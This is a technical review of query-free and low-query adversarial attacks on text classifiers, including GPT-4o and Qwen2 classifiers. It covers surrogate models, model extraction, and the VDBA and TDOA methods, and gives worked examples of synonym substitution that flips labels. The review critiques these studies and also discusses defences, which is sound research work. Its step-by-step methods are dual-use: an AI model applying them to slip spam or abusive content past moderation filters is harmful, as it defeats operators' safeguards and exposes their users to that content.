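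Papernot and colleagues tried two seed sets: 150 images from the standard test collection of digits, and 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. The resulting surrogates reached only 81.20% and 67.00% accuracy, compared with 94.97% for the MetaMind classifier. When the researchers altered 10,000 digits to fool these surrogates, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% and 78.72% of them, respectively, so the home-made digits worked nearly as well as the standard ones. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, attacks from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71.42%. Papernot and colleagues conclude that a surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its attacks transfer.

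An attacker on a text classifier has to find or write real texts. Shifting existing inputs slightly to make new ones doesn't work on text, because words are discrete. Random inputs probably don't help either, since surrogates learned nothing when Papernot and colleagues labelled images of random noise.

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, dropped the queries altogether. ("No-box" is the image researchers' name for a zero-query attack.) Their attacker has at most 20 labelled images from two classes. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorises them, and attacks on it hardly transfer, so they trained auto-encoders instead. An auto-encoder compresses an image and then reconstructs an image from the compressed version. In their best method, the network has to turn every image of a class into the same "prototype" image of that class. It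 minimises

(1/n) Σ [(1 − yᵢ) ‖D(E(xᵢ)) − x⁽⁰⁾‖² + yᵢ ‖D(E(xᵢ)) − x⁽¹⁾‖²],

where E compresses, D reconstructs, yᵢ is the class of image xᵢ (0 or 1), and x⁽⁰⁾ and x⁽¹⁾ are the two prototypes. The network can do well only if it learns to tell the classes apart.

Li and colleagues altered 5,000 photographs and measured how accurately eight image classifiers labelled them. The average accuracy was 81.29% when the surrogate was an ordinary classifier trained on 20 images, and 33.94% with the prototype method. It was slightly higher, 36.26%, even when the surrogate was a network trained on the same 1.2 million images as the victims. On Clarifai's commercial system for recognising celebrities, accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40% with ten face images for each surrogate, and to 33.67% with a smaller limit on how far the pixels could change.

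The ten or twenty images include the one the attacker is about to alter. Li and colleagues say so, and this doesn't weaken their claim, but it means they never used a surrogate to alter an image it hadn't seen in training.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define this setting as a no-box threat model in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker has no access to the victim's training data or outputs, and holds only a few samples that the victim very probably classifies correctly. Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker with as many samples as the operator had could simply train an equivalent model, so forbidding access to the training data would mean nothing. Like Roth and colleagues, they exclude inputs that the victim already gets wrong. An attacker who never sees an output can't check this, so she has to assume that the victim is accurate on inputs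 like hers.

Their own attack targets the early layers of an image network, which detect simple features such as edges and turn out much the same whether the network learns from a few images or from millions. Seven classifiers averaged 66.99% accuracy on unaltered images. The same standard attack reduced this to 40.69% when it targeted the small surrogate's final output, and to 26.17% when it targeted the early layers. In text, a downloaded language model probably plays a similar part, since it already has general features that can't be learned from a few dozen sentences.

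All of this assumes that the small dataset resembles the victim's data and has the same classes. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, doubt that an attacker who knows nothing about a model would know its exact classes and training data. They give the example of a hospital system that judges pain from facial expressions. A patient seeking drugs might want to fool it and could photograph plenty of faces. But the patient couldn't query the system and wouldn't know which of the many medical pain scales it used. Another example is malware, where every antivirus product has its own changing list of malware families. They also give the attacker only one try, reasoning that a failure alerts the defender.

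They trained surrogate and victim models on image sets that shared anything from none to all of their data and classes. Less sharing could reduce transfer considerably, but success didn't rise steadily with overlap, and the pattern differed between datasets, so an attacker can't easily predict whether her attack will work. To address this, they compute the alteration many times, hiding a random selection of the surrogate's classes each time, and average the results so that the alteration doesn't depend on a class the victim may not have. They report that this lets the attacker reliably estimate a minimum success rate. The problem applies equally to a prompted LLM, because its operator can rewrite the list of labels in a minute.

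### Copying a text classifier by querying it

For text, the nearest equivalent to Papernot and colleagues' method is model extraction, in which an attacker sends many real texts to a service and trains a copy on the answers. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, did this to four BERT classifiers that returned full probabilities. Two judged the sentiment of reviews, and the other two sorted news and blog posts by topic. The table compares attackers who held different texts, giving the accuracy of each copy in percent. For the copies made from reviews and from news, the attacker sent as many texts as the operator had used in training.

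| Texts the attacker sent | Trustpilot reviews | Yelp reviews | AG news | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own training texts | 86.5 | 95.7 | 94.5 | 96.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 85.3 | 94.1 | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| News articles | 84.2 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 83.1 |
| (Accuracy of the victim itself) | 85.5 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 97.1 |

Using texts from the wrong domain reduced the copied model's accuracy only slightly on the sentiment tasks. An attacker who sent news articles to a classifier of Yelp reviews still got a copy with 91.1% accuracy. The drop was much larger for blog posts.

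He and colleagues then used the copy's gradients to choose typos to add to texts, and sent the altered texts to the original classifiers. Using only texts from a suitable domain, they fooled the classifiers with 35.5% to 64.9% of the altered texts, depending on the dataset. TextFooler, run on the same copies without gradients, succeeded with 17.3% to 34.7%. When the operator returned only hard labels, the gradient attack's success rate fell to between 21.6% and 51.4%, so withholding the probabilities helped somewhat but didn't stop the attack.

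These attackers sent between 7,098 and 520,000 texts, which cost $7.10 to $520 at Google's prices of the time. He and colleagues add that a tenth as many texts are often enough for a good copy, but that is still about 700 for the smallest dataset. Fifty texts would be under 1% of that full dataset. The results show that an attacker with many texts and many queries can do without the victim's training data, but they don't show what happens when she has few of both.

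### Who holds fifty victim texts?

Wang and colleagues justify using victim texts as auxiliary data by saying that they are "generally more accessible to attackers during the attack than the training data". *No Query, No Access* relies on a similar idea, and its attack uses "only victim texts".

An attacker must have a text to alter it, so *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) doesn't count access to the texts she wants to corrupt as an assumption. It separates these from a reference dataset, which resembles the victim's training data and which she uses for preparation. But this reasoning only guarantees her the one text she is working on. Wang and colleagues need her to have fifty at once, varied enough for a surrogate to learn something about the classifier. Whether she does depends on who she is. The entries below are estimates based on each attacker's circumstances,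 since nobody seems to have surveyed real attackers.

| Attacker | Texts she wants to alter | Do they resemble each other? | Can she edit them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer with her own messages | Dozens to thousands | Strongly; often one template, and all of them spam | Yes |
| Marketplace seller with fake reviews | Perhaps a few dozen | Yes; one product, nearly all praise | Only those she wrote |
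| Person with one text to get through | One | Nothing to compare it with | Yes |
| Outsider who wants other people's texts misread | As many as she can read | They vary widely | No |
| Competitor who wants the service to look bad | As many as she likes | As varied as she likes | Yes |

The spammer seems to fit the premise best, since she wrote the messages and can change every word. But they are all spam. If the filter works, it gives all fifty the same label, and a surrogate can't learn the boundary between two categories from examples of one. An attack that groups the texts by similarity might just separate adverts for pills from adverts for loans. She can easily fix this by adding ordinary mail from her own inbox, but those messages are same-domain texts that she doesn't intend to alter.

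An attacker may not need a surrogate model. *Talking Like a Phisher* (2025) used four LLMs to reword transcripts of scam phone calls and tested ten classifiers on 100 of the reworded transcripts. The classifiers' accuracy dropped consistently. An attacker can ask an LLM to reword a single script without any auxiliary data.

Customers write most of the reviews on a marketplace, and a seller can edit only the ones she has written or paid for, which are presumably all favourable. A seller who runs her own web shop could edit every review on it, from one star to five, so she would have the varied collection that the premise describes. But she seems to have little reason to search for synonyms that make a classifier misread a one-star review when she could delete the review.

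The premise fails for a person with a single text, such as a comment or a job application. Wang and colleagues sort their fifty texts into three groups, which requires at least three texts, and even Li and colleagues' smallest experiment used two images. She could collect similar texts or have an LLM write some, but she would then be preparing the attack on texts other than the one she wants to use it on.

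By contrast, an outsider who wants a filter to delete a rival's harmless posts can read thousands of them, but to change one she would have to intercept it before it reached the classifier. Someone with that access could probably block the post directly. If she publishes an altered copy under her own name, the filter deletes that copy, not the rival's post.

He and colleagues suggest that a competitor could collect a service's mistakes and use them in advertising. The competitor can alter copies of any texts, from every category, because it doesn't matter whose texts they are. A researcher who samples fifty sentences from a benchmark is in the same position. So the premise holds most fully for an attacker who wants to demonstrate errors and has no particular text to get past the classifier.

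The comparison with training data is also less favourable than it sounds, because an LLM classifier has no training data for its task. The relevant comparison is with labelled data from the same task, which is free to download for common tasks. This includes SST5 and Emotion, the two datasets Wang and colleagues use in their main experiments, whose web addresses they list. Someone attacking a sentiment classifier could get thousands of labelled reviews more easily than fifty varied reviews that she wants to alter and can alter. The claim that auxiliary data is easier to get is more convincing for a private task with its own categories, such as a company's system for sorting complaints between departments. No public dataset would have those labels, but a customer could write fifty complaints in an afternoon.

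### Preparing on the texts under attack

The cases also differ in whether the attacker alters the texts she prepared on. A spammer might train a surrogate on her fifty messages and then alter those fifty. A person with one comment has to prepare on other texts and then attack one that was not used to train the surrogate. Li and colleagues tested the first situation, with images. Wang and colleagues define victim texts as the targets of the attack, so their fifty auxiliary texts are also texts to be altered.

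Papernot and colleagues tested the second. At most 150 of the 10,000 digits they altered were in the larger seed set, so those digits account for at most 1.5 percentage points of the 84.24% success rate. None of the trackpad digits were among the 10,000.

Results on the texts used to train the surrogate may not carry over to new ones, partly because a surrogate trained on a tiny set tends to memorise it. If the attacker had the service label her fifty texts, the surrogate will probably match the service's labels on nearly all of them but may often differ on a new text. If the service labels a new review negative and the surrogate labels it positive, the attacker will swap words until the surrogate's label changes to negative, which pushes the review further towards the label the service had already given it.

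Suppose, for illustration, that the surrogate agrees with the service on all of the fifty texts but on only 60% of new ones. Suppose also that 70% of alterations transfer when the two agree on the original text, and none transfer when they disagree. The attack would then succeed on 70% of the fifty texts and 42% of new ones. An attacker could notice the disagreement by reading her own text or querying the service once, but she would still lack a surrogate that agrees with the service on that text.

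A small set also covers few words. Fifty film-review sentences of 20 words each contain at most 1,000 different words, and fewer if many repeat. The surrogate can't learn from the set how the service treats any other word, so it has to rely on its pre-training. When the attacker ranks the words of a new review by their effect on the surrogate, the ranking is therefore partly a guess. It is less of a guess for the fifty texts themselves, because the surrogate was trained on every word of them in context.

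The size of the loss is hard to predict. Li and colleagues' surrogates correctly classified only 73.12% of new images from the same two classes, where guessing would give 50%. Low accuracy on new images may not make an attack less effective, because Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial examples from weak surrogates could transfer as well as those from stronger ones, and all of their surrogates were used on mostly new images. Neither result concerns text.

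The number of queries needed for preparation differs too. An attacker who has the service label every text she will later alter needs at least one query per text before the attack begins. An attacker who prepares on fifty texts and then alters 5,000 others needs a hundredth of a preparation query per altered text. The second attacker is much more worrying for a filter's operator, because one afternoon's preparation would work for months.

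Researchers could easily measure the difference by training the surrogate on fifty texts, altering those fifty and fifty new ones from the same source, and reporting the two success rates separately. The rate on the training texts is relevant to a spammer who sends the same messages she prepared on, while the rate on the new texts is relevant to someone with a single comment who has to prepare on other people's texts.

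## Attacks built from unlabelled victim texts with no queries

An attacker normally needs a label for each of her texts to train a surrogate model. If she can't query the service and nobody has published labelled texts for its task, she has to invent the labels. *No Query, No Access* introduces the Victim Data-based Attack (VDBA), which groups the texts she wants to alter and uses the groups as labels. She trains surrogates to predict which group a text belongs to, changes each text until a surrogate puts it in a different group, and submits the result. She doesn't need the service's answers or its list of labels.

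### From a set of texts to one submission

Suppose the attacker has n texts, x₁ to xₙ. She runs a free pre-trained model on each text to get an embedding E(xᵢ), and a clustering algorithm C splits the embeddings into two groups. Each text's group number becomes its pseudo-label, which gives her the dataset

D = {(xᵢ, ŷᵢ) : i = 1, …, n}, with ŷᵢ = C(E(xᵢ)) ∈ {0, 1}.

The researchers call this a shadow dataset. The algorithm groups embeddings only by how close together they are, so the two groups have no labels. With film reviews, the attacker hopes that one group is mostly favourable and the other mostly unfavourable.

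She trains a first surrogate on D to predict the group from the text. Then she splits the texts in group 0 into two smaller groups and trains another surrogate to tell those apart. She does the same with group 1, and can keep splitting the smaller groups. With the 2,210 test texts of SST5 and even splits, the first surrogate would train on all 2,210, the next two on 1,105 each, and the four after that on about 550 each. Three complete levels make 7 surrogates and four make 15, but the researchers report 8.

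She now runs five existing attack methods against each surrogate. The surrogates are on her own computer, so she can read their probabilities and query them as often as she likes. With 8 surrogates and 5 attacks she gets up to 40 altered versions of every text, and she can submit only one if she wants to make no queries. She chooses by a score:

score(x′) = 3 · [P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x′)] + 1 · Sim(x, x′).

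P(ŷ | x) is the surrogate's probability for the text's original group, so the bracket measures how far the alteration lowered that probability. Sim is the similarity between the original and the altered text. The thresholds are 0.35 for the drop in probability and 0.85 for the similarity. Here are four invented candidates for one review, with a starting probability of 0.95:

| Candidate | Probability after the change | Drop | Similarity | Score | Passes both thresholds? |
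|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 2.85 | Yes |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 2.32 | Yes |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3.50 | No, too different |
| D | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.59 | No, drop too small |

She submits A. B is closer to the original, but similarity hardly affects the choice among candidates that pass the thresholds. Their similarities all lie between 0.85 and 1, so similarity can change the score by at most 0.15, the same as a 0.05 difference in the drop in the surrogate's probability. In practice, the highest-scoring candidate is the one that lowers that probability most.

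This is the opposite of TextFooler's rule, which selects the text closest to the original among those that flip the label. TextFooler's attacker can stop at the smallest change because she knows from the victim model that the label has flipped. An attacker without queries wants a margin in case the victim model's boundary lies somewhere other than she expects.

The weakness is that the score compares probabilities from different surrogates as if they were comparable. A surrogate that is unusually easy to fool will produce the largest drops, so its candidates will tend to be chosen. But being easy to fool doesn't make a surrogate similar to the victim model, and an attacker who never sees the victim's answers can't find out which surrogate resembles the victim most.

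### Does crossing a coarse boundary change the label?

A surrogate that knows only two groups might seem useless against a classifier with five or six labels. The researchers rely on a hypothesis to connect them, which says that if an alteration moves a text across a coarse boundary, it will also change the text's fine label. Wang and colleagues use the same hypothesis in their later attack. For a surrogate f, a victim model F, a text x and its altered version x′, it amounts to

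f(x) ≠ f(x′) ⇒ F(x) ≠ F(x′).

Suppose the victim's label always determines the surrogate's group, so that every text labelled "negative" or "very negative" falls in group 0 and every text labelled "positive" or "very positive" in group 1. Two texts with the same label are then always in the same group, so two texts in different groups must have different labels.

The attack should work on "Mike hate this awful food". The victim model labels this text "very negative", and the surrogate puts it in group 0 with other complaints. If the attacker's synonyms move it to group 1, and the groups do follow the labels, the victim model can't still label it "very negative". The new label may not be "positive", but any change of label counts as a success in an untargeted attack.

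Neutral reviews, such as "The film runs for two hours and follows three sisters," don't belong on either side of a split between praise and complaint, so the clustering algorithm scatters them over both. Suppose the surrogate gives this review a probability of 0.60 for group 0, and replacing "runs" with "lasts" and "follows" with "pursues" lowers that to 0.20. The drop of 0.40 passes the threshold and the text has changed groups. But a sensible classifier would call both versions neutral, so the attack has failed without the attacker knowing.

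The researchers acknowledge the problem with neutral texts and try to address it by splitting the groups repeatedly. The first surrogate might separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, with neutral reviews in both groups. Splitting the unfavourable group again could put complaints in one half and lukewarm and neutral reviews in the other. A surrogate trained on that split might then push a neutral review towards "negative", which changes its label. This helps if the smaller groups follow the labels better than the larger ones did. The procedure doesn't guarantee that, because the algorithm splits on whatever separates the embeddings best.

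The two groups could easily differ by the subject of the film, since embeddings capture topic better than sentiment. One might contain reviews of comedies and the other reviews of war films. Replacing "battle" with "quarrel" could then change the surrogate's prediction without making the review more positive. Grouping by topic would help with a task such as sorting news by topic, because the groups would be close to the classifier's categories.

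Wang and colleagues describe another case where the hypothesis fails, involving classifiers that can return several labels at once. A text labelled "disappointment", "annoyance", "remorse" and "surprise" would probably fall in a negative group. If the attacker pushes it into the non-negative group, the victim model may still return "surprise", which is not a negative emotion. They also point out that an attack that stops as soon as the surrogate's label flips tends to leave the text close to the surrogate's boundary, where the victim model's label may well differ from the surrogate's. VDBA's threshold on the drop in probability seems to partly guard against this.

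A deeper difficulty is that the attack has to preserve a text's meaning while moving it to a group defined by meaning. Small changes can move a review that is already near the border between groups. They can't move a furious review unless they make it less furious, which the similarity threshold is meant to prevent. If the surrogate reassigns such a review anyway, it has most likely made a mistake, and the altered text's embedding is probably still nearer to the centre of its old group, in which case the review hasn't crossed the coarse boundary. The attack can still succeed if the victim model makes the same mistake, as in ordinary transfer, but the argument about coarse and fine labels no longer explains why it should.

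The attacker could test the groups without contacting the service by reading forty of her own texts and checking whether the groups separate praise from complaint. She could also skip the clustering and ask another LLM to mark each text as favourable or unfavourable, which leaves no trace on the service. For common tasks this would probably give better pseudo-labels. VDBA's labelling method has a clearer advantage when the attacker doesn't know the categories, though she then can't tell whether the groups match them.

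### More surrogates and the choice of one candidate

*No Query, No Access* includes a theorem that an attack is more likely to succeed with more surrogates. The reasoning is the same as for rolling a die several times to get at least one six. If candidates made with surrogate j fool the victim model with probability pⱼ, and the successes are independent, then the probability that at least one of m surrogates produces a success is

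1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ).

Each extra surrogate multiplies the chance that they all fail by a number below one, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises. With eight surrogates that each succeed 20% of the time, the formula gives 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%.

The assumption of independence is hard to defend here. The surrogates train on nested subsets of the same texts, so the first one's training set contains every text used to train the four at the third level. They also start from free pre-trained models, which will behave alike in many ways. If all eight succeeded on exactly the same texts, the probability of at least one success would stay at 20% however many she trained.

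Even if the surrogates had nothing in common, their successes would also be correlated because some texts are harder to flip than others. Some reviews are so emphatic that no synonym will change their label, while others are close to the boundary between two labels. Suppose that half the texts can't be flipped at all, and that each surrogate independently succeeds on the other half 40% of the time. A single surrogate still averages 20%, but the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁸), or about 49%, and adding more surrogates can't raise it above 50%.

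The theorem also gives the chance that at least one of the forty candidates succeeds, but the attacker has to send one without knowing which will. If she picked at random in the example above, she would succeed 20% of the time whether she used one surrogate or eight. Extra surrogates help only if the score tends to be higher for candidates that fool the victim model. They might even hurt, because a larger pool gives more chances for a candidate to get the highest score through a quirk of one surrogate.

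An attacker could achieve the 49% success rate by trying one version after another until the service let one through. A person posting a comment might do that if she could tolerate up to seven removals. But each attempt would query the service, and VDBA differs from other attacks in needing no queries. A spammer gains nothing from sending eight versions to eight groups of recipients, because the share of messages that arrive is the average success rate of the versions, not the chance that at least one works.

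### Results on trained classifiers

In the main experiment, the attacker has every text in the SST5 or Emotion test set, without labels. The victim models are DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, and RoBERTa, a version trained for longer on more text. Without any queries, VDBA achieved attack success rates (ASR) from 42.05% to 52.08%. The 52.08% is the highest success rate, not a gain over another method, although the abstract calls it an "ASR improvement". Running the attack for more rounds raised the success rate but made the altered texts less similar to the originals.

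These results are good for an attacker who has never seen the victim model's output. However, they require her to have the whole test set, and they were measured only on texts she also used to train the surrogates. The researchers also tried much smaller sets of texts.

An attacker with 2,210 reviews would have little reason to avoid queries if the service were a rented model, because labelling them all would cost roughly $1.55 at the GPT-4o prices used earlier (about $0.0007 per query). VDBA makes more sense against a filter that returns no labels.

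The comparison with other attacks is harder to interpret because the researchers limited the competing methods, which do query the victim model, to 35 queries per text. On a 20-word review, an attack that ranks words as TextFooler does would use 21 queries for the ranking, leaving 14 for trying synonyms. TextFooler needed 166 queries on average for reviews of this length. The comparison therefore shows how well these methods work with far fewer queries than they need.

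Methods designed for a small query budget do far better. The hard-label attack of Guo and colleagues made BERT misclassify about nine in ten short film reviews with 50 queries each. That figure isn't directly comparable with VDBA's, because the reviews have two labels and VDBA's result is for five or six. But it suggests that a few dozen well-used queries can help an attacker more than a large set of unlabelled texts.

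Two details make the comparison even less reliable. The researchers refer readers to an appendix with results for the competing methods without a query limit, but the paper doesn't contain it. Also, one competitor, CT-GAT, used about 37.5 queries per text on SST5 with RoBERTa as the victim, which is above the stated cap. The excess is small and, if anything, favours CT-GAT, so it doesn't cast doubt on the ranking, but the cap wasn't strict.

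### Results on LLM classifiers

The researchers then tested VDBA on three LLMs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2. Its success rate ranged from 27.65% to 45.99%, compared with 16.15% to 27.36% for the baseline, CT-GAT.

CT-GAT is a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues describe it as a method that uses a pre-trained BERT model to alter words and needs the victim model's probabilities. They tested it on three multi-label classifiers and two datasets, measuring the share of a text's original labels that each attack removed. CT-GAT removed between 9.31% and 16.91%, while three older methods (BAE, DeepWordBug and TextBugger) removed between 20.92% and 39.04%. The victims and the measure of success differ from those in the VDBA tests, but a comparison with one of the stronger methods would have been a better test of VDBA.

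It is also unclear how CT-GAT ran on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues left it out of their tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and compared only attacks that work from hard labels, because those models gave them no probabilities. *No Query, No Access* doesn't give a query count for CT-GAT on the LLMs. If CT-GAT received no useful feedback, both methods in effect worked without feedback from the victim model, and the comparison shows that VDBA's surrogates are better than the general attack patterns CT-GAT learned. If CT-GAT did receive useful feedback, VDBA's lead is more impressive.

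The success rates are surprisingly high compared with other results on LLM classifiers. PromptAttack almost never succeeded in the tests by Sultana and colleagues. The word-level attacks of Bethany and colleagues used a surrogate trained on real labels and got past LLM-based fact-checkers less than 4% of the time. Pseudo-labels from clustering are unlikely to be ten times as useful as real ones.

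The tasks probably explain much of the gap. Spam filters, hate-speech filters and fact-checkers choose between categories that are far apart, while SST5 has separate labels for "negative" and "very negative", and Emotion has separate labels for "joy" and "love". When labels are this close, almost any edit may change an LLM's answer. A useful test would replace the same number of words with random synonyms, without a surrogate, and measure how often the label changes. The difference between that rate and VDBA's would be the part of the success that comes from the clustering and the surrogates. If random synonyms changed 25% of the labels, the clustering and surrogates would account for under 3 points of VDBA's lowest success rate, 27.65%, and about 21 points of its highest.

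According to the abstract, VDBA "poses a significant threat to LLMs". That may be fair for services that grade sentiment on a fine scale. The experiments don't include a spam or hate-speech filter, and the low success rates other researchers found on such tasks are a reason to expect a much smaller threat there.

### Defences and newer models

The researchers also ran VDBA against defended models, but they show the success rates only in a chart, so it is hard to judge how much protection, if any, the defences gave. Rusert and Srinivasan's experiment gives some idea of what a defence might do. Their attacker had an exact copy of the website's classifier, but a hidden sampling step still stopped most of her attacks on long film reviews. A VDBA attacker is in a worse position, since her surrogates aren't copies of the victim and she learns nothing about a defence until she has submitted her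 text. However, sampling may work less well on SST5's short sentences, because a random sample of a 20-word sentence may lose the meaning along with the altered words.

OpenAI and Alibaba have since superseded the LLMs in these tests, GPT-4o and Qwen2, which came out in mid-2024. No published study seems to have repeated VDBA on models from 2026. Newer models might resist better because they follow a text's meaning more closely. This might not help much on SST5, where careful human readers could also disagree about whether a sentence is "negative" or "very negative". A better model should have more of an advantage in a filter with clearly separated categories, so the old figures probably overstate the risk to such filters. The closest update is by Wang and colleagues, who included the later GPT-4.1, but their attacker asks the service to label her fifty texts before she starts.

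## Attacks built from fifty victim texts labelled by the service

VDBA's attacker can't tell whether her groups match the service's categories. If the service shows her its labels, she can have it label a few dozen of her texts and build the groups from those answers. Wang and colleagues published such an attack, the Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack (TDOA), in September 2025. The attacker has the service label fifty victim texts, trains a surrogate on the labelled texts, and alters her texts to fool the surrogate. Wang and colleagues designed TDOA for dynamic outputs, meaning answers that vary in number or fall outside the list of permitted labels.

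### Answers that vary in number and wording

Wang and colleagues test the two cases separately. They use multi-label classifiers, which can return several labels for one text, and LLMs, which can return labels that aren't on the list. An LLM that assigns several labels could do both at once.

Attacks like TextFooler track only the probability of the text's original label. If a multi-label classifier gives a birthday message the labels "joy", "love" and "surprise", an attacker who tracks "joy" may push it below the classifier's cut-off but leave "love" and "surprise" in place. Her word ranking is also unreliable, because a word that supports "joy" may do nothing for the other two. Answers outside the label list can also make an attack stop too early. If the service answers "Joy" for the original text and "Happy" after a synonym swap, an attack that compares the two strings records a success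 and stops, although the answers mean the same thing.

Wang and colleagues' claim that nobody had addressed attacks in this setting before is too strong for multi-label classifiers. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) defines untargeted attacks and targeted ones, in which the attacker chooses one set of labels to change and another to leave alone. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) presents attacks on classifiers that assign several kinds of toxicity to one text. The claim is safer for LLM answers outside the label list.

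How often LLMs give labels outside the allowed set depends mostly on the prompt. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, asked seven small open models to name the emotion in 36,308 Reddit comments that human annotators had sorted into 28 categories. When the prompt didn't list the categories, between 18.5% and 49.3% of the answers, depending on the model, matched none of them. For "Btw–I love your flair!", which the annotators had marked as love, one model answered "Positive Emotional State". When the prompt listed the categories, the share fell to between 1.0% and 19.4%, and with only four broad categories it was 0.5% or less.

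Larger or specially trained models also produce labels outside the set they are given. According to *Large Language Models on Fine-grained Emotion Detection Dataset with Data Augmentation* (2024), GPT-4 invented labels for 89 of 1,000 texts from the same Reddit collection and gave almost every text at least two labels. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a fixed set of labels used labels outside that set in only 100 of 39,172 cases. Most of the invented labels were plausible, such as "shipping-issue".

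An operator can prevent invalid labels or handle them afterwards. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, prevent them with constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every word or word fragment that can't continue a permitted label. The pipeline in *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) turns an invalid label into an embedding and replaces it with the nearest valid label, or rejects it if none is close enough.

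A careless rule for handling unusable answers could help an attacker more than a wrong label would. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), a study of offensiveness and politeness ratings, GPT-4o gave 22 unusable answers. In 14 cases it answered a Polish text in Polish, and in the other eight it misread a very short text or a question and asked for more input. The researchers recorded unusable answers as "not offensive" or "not polite", which was harmless in their study. But a filter that treated unusable answers as "not offensive" would let through any comment that led to one.

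For SST5, Wang and colleagues list all five labels in the prompt, so GPT-4o probably rarely gave a label outside the list, though they don't report how often it did. Their LLM results are therefore best read as results for a hard-label classifier with a nearly fixed set of labels. Their multi-label experiments are the better test of dynamic outputs.

### Turning fifty answers into a surrogate

The attacker starts with auxiliary texts x₁ to xₙ, where n is 50, and sends each one to the service. Let yᵢ be whatever comes back for xᵢ, whether one label, four labels or a word that isn't on the list. She uses a pre-trained model, here a version of T5, to compute an embedding of the text and another of the labels, and joins the two lists of numbers end to end:

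Eᵢ = [E(xᵢ) ; E(yᵢ)].

K-means then sorts the fifty joined lists into three groups, and each text's group number cᵢ becomes its coarse label. Every text has exactly one of three labels, however many labels the service returned.

Joining the embeddings matters because of how K-means measures distance. The squared distance between two joined lists is the sum of two parts:

‖Eᵢ − Eⱼ‖² = ‖E(xᵢ) − E(xⱼ)‖² + ‖E(yᵢ) − E(yⱼ)‖².

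If two reviews got the same label, the label half is zero. If one got "Joy" and the other "Happy", it should be small. Reviews of very different films can therefore end up in the same group because the service gave them similar labels. VDBA can't ensure this because it groups reviews by text alone. The text half can still outweigh the label half, so similar labels don't guarantee the same group.

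There is some evidence that emotional texts fall into a few broad groups. When Iyer and colleagues clustered the internal representations of their seven models, the clearest split was into two groups that largely separated positive from negative emotions, though neutral and ambiguous comments didn't follow it neatly. However, they had prompted the models to identify the emotion, and in a comparison on one model this matched the emotion labels better than feeding in the raw text. TDOA embeds texts without such a prompt, so most of the separation between groups may have to come from the label half.

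The attacker next trains a surrogate f on the pairs (xᵢ, cᵢ). The surrogate has 12 layers, like the standard version of BERT. Wang and colleagues train it with three passes through the data in batches of 32 texts. Fifty texts make two batches, so training consists of six parameter updates. They don't say whether the surrogate starts from pre-trained weights, but it almost certainly does, because six updates would leave a randomly initialised network close to random. Even a pre-trained model can't learn much about a particular service in six small steps.

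The stated loss is the squared difference between the coarse label and the surrogate's output. If the coarse labels are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, this loss would penalize confusing 0 with 2 four times as much as confusing 0 with 1, even though K-means numbers its groups arbitrarily. The later steps need a probability for each of the three labels, so the code may well do something more conventional.

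### Choosing a direction and altering the text

Instead of pushing a text just over the nearest boundary, TDOA pushes it towards the coarse label that is farthest away. This is Wang and colleagues' remedy for altered texts that stop too close to the surrogate's boundary. They represent each coarse label c by the average embedding of its texts,

E(c) = (1/n_c) Σ E(xᵢ), over the n_c texts with cᵢ = c,

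and measure the distance from a victim text x as d(x, c) = 1 − cos(E(x), E(c)). The label with the largest distance is the farthest label, c*. This step uses only the text embeddings, so the attacker can apply it to a text that the service has never labelled. It also lets subject matter back in, because the farthest group may be the one whose texts are about the most different things.

She then ranks the words of x by how much deleting each one raises the surrogate's probability for c*:

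PS(w) = P(c* | x without w) − P(c* | x).

She replaces words in descending order of score, swapping each for the synonym that raises P(c* | x) the most. She stops when the surrogate assigns a different coarse label or the similarity score falls to 0.94 or below.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with "Mike hate this awful food". Here c* is the label C₀, and the surrogate gives it a probability of 0.06. Deleting "hate" and "awful" raises that probability the most, and "abhor" is the best replacement for "hate". The other numbers below are invented. Suppose the sentence's cosine similarities to C₀, C₁ and C₂ are 0.70, 0.88 and 0.79. The distances are then 0.30, 0.12 and 0.21, so C₀ is the farthest. The surrogate currently labels the sentence C₁, with a probability of 0.83.

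| Word deleted | P(C₀) | Priority score |
|---|---|---|
| Mike | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| hate | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| this | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| awful | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| food | 0.09 | 0.03 |

She tries synonyms for "hate" first. "Detest" raises P(C₀) to 0.14 and "abhor" raises it to 0.22, so she keeps "abhor". C₁ still leads with 0.65 and the similarity score is 0.98, so she goes on to "awful". "Dreadful" raises P(C₀) to 0.35 and "lousy" raises it to 0.47. With "lousy", P(C₁) drops to 0.41, so the surrogate's label changes to C₀, and the similarity is 0.96. She then sends "Mike abhor this lousy food" to the service. TextFooler's attacker reached the same sentence in the earlier example by sending ten queries to the service, whereas this attacker sent all ten to the surrogate.

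The stopping rule lets the attack return the first version whose similarity reaches or falls below the 0.94 threshold, even if the surrogate's label hasn't changed. If "lousy" had lowered the similarity to 0.93 without changing that label, the attacker would still have submitted the sentence. This may be uncommon, since the average similarity was 0.972 to 0.974 in the tests on GPT models.

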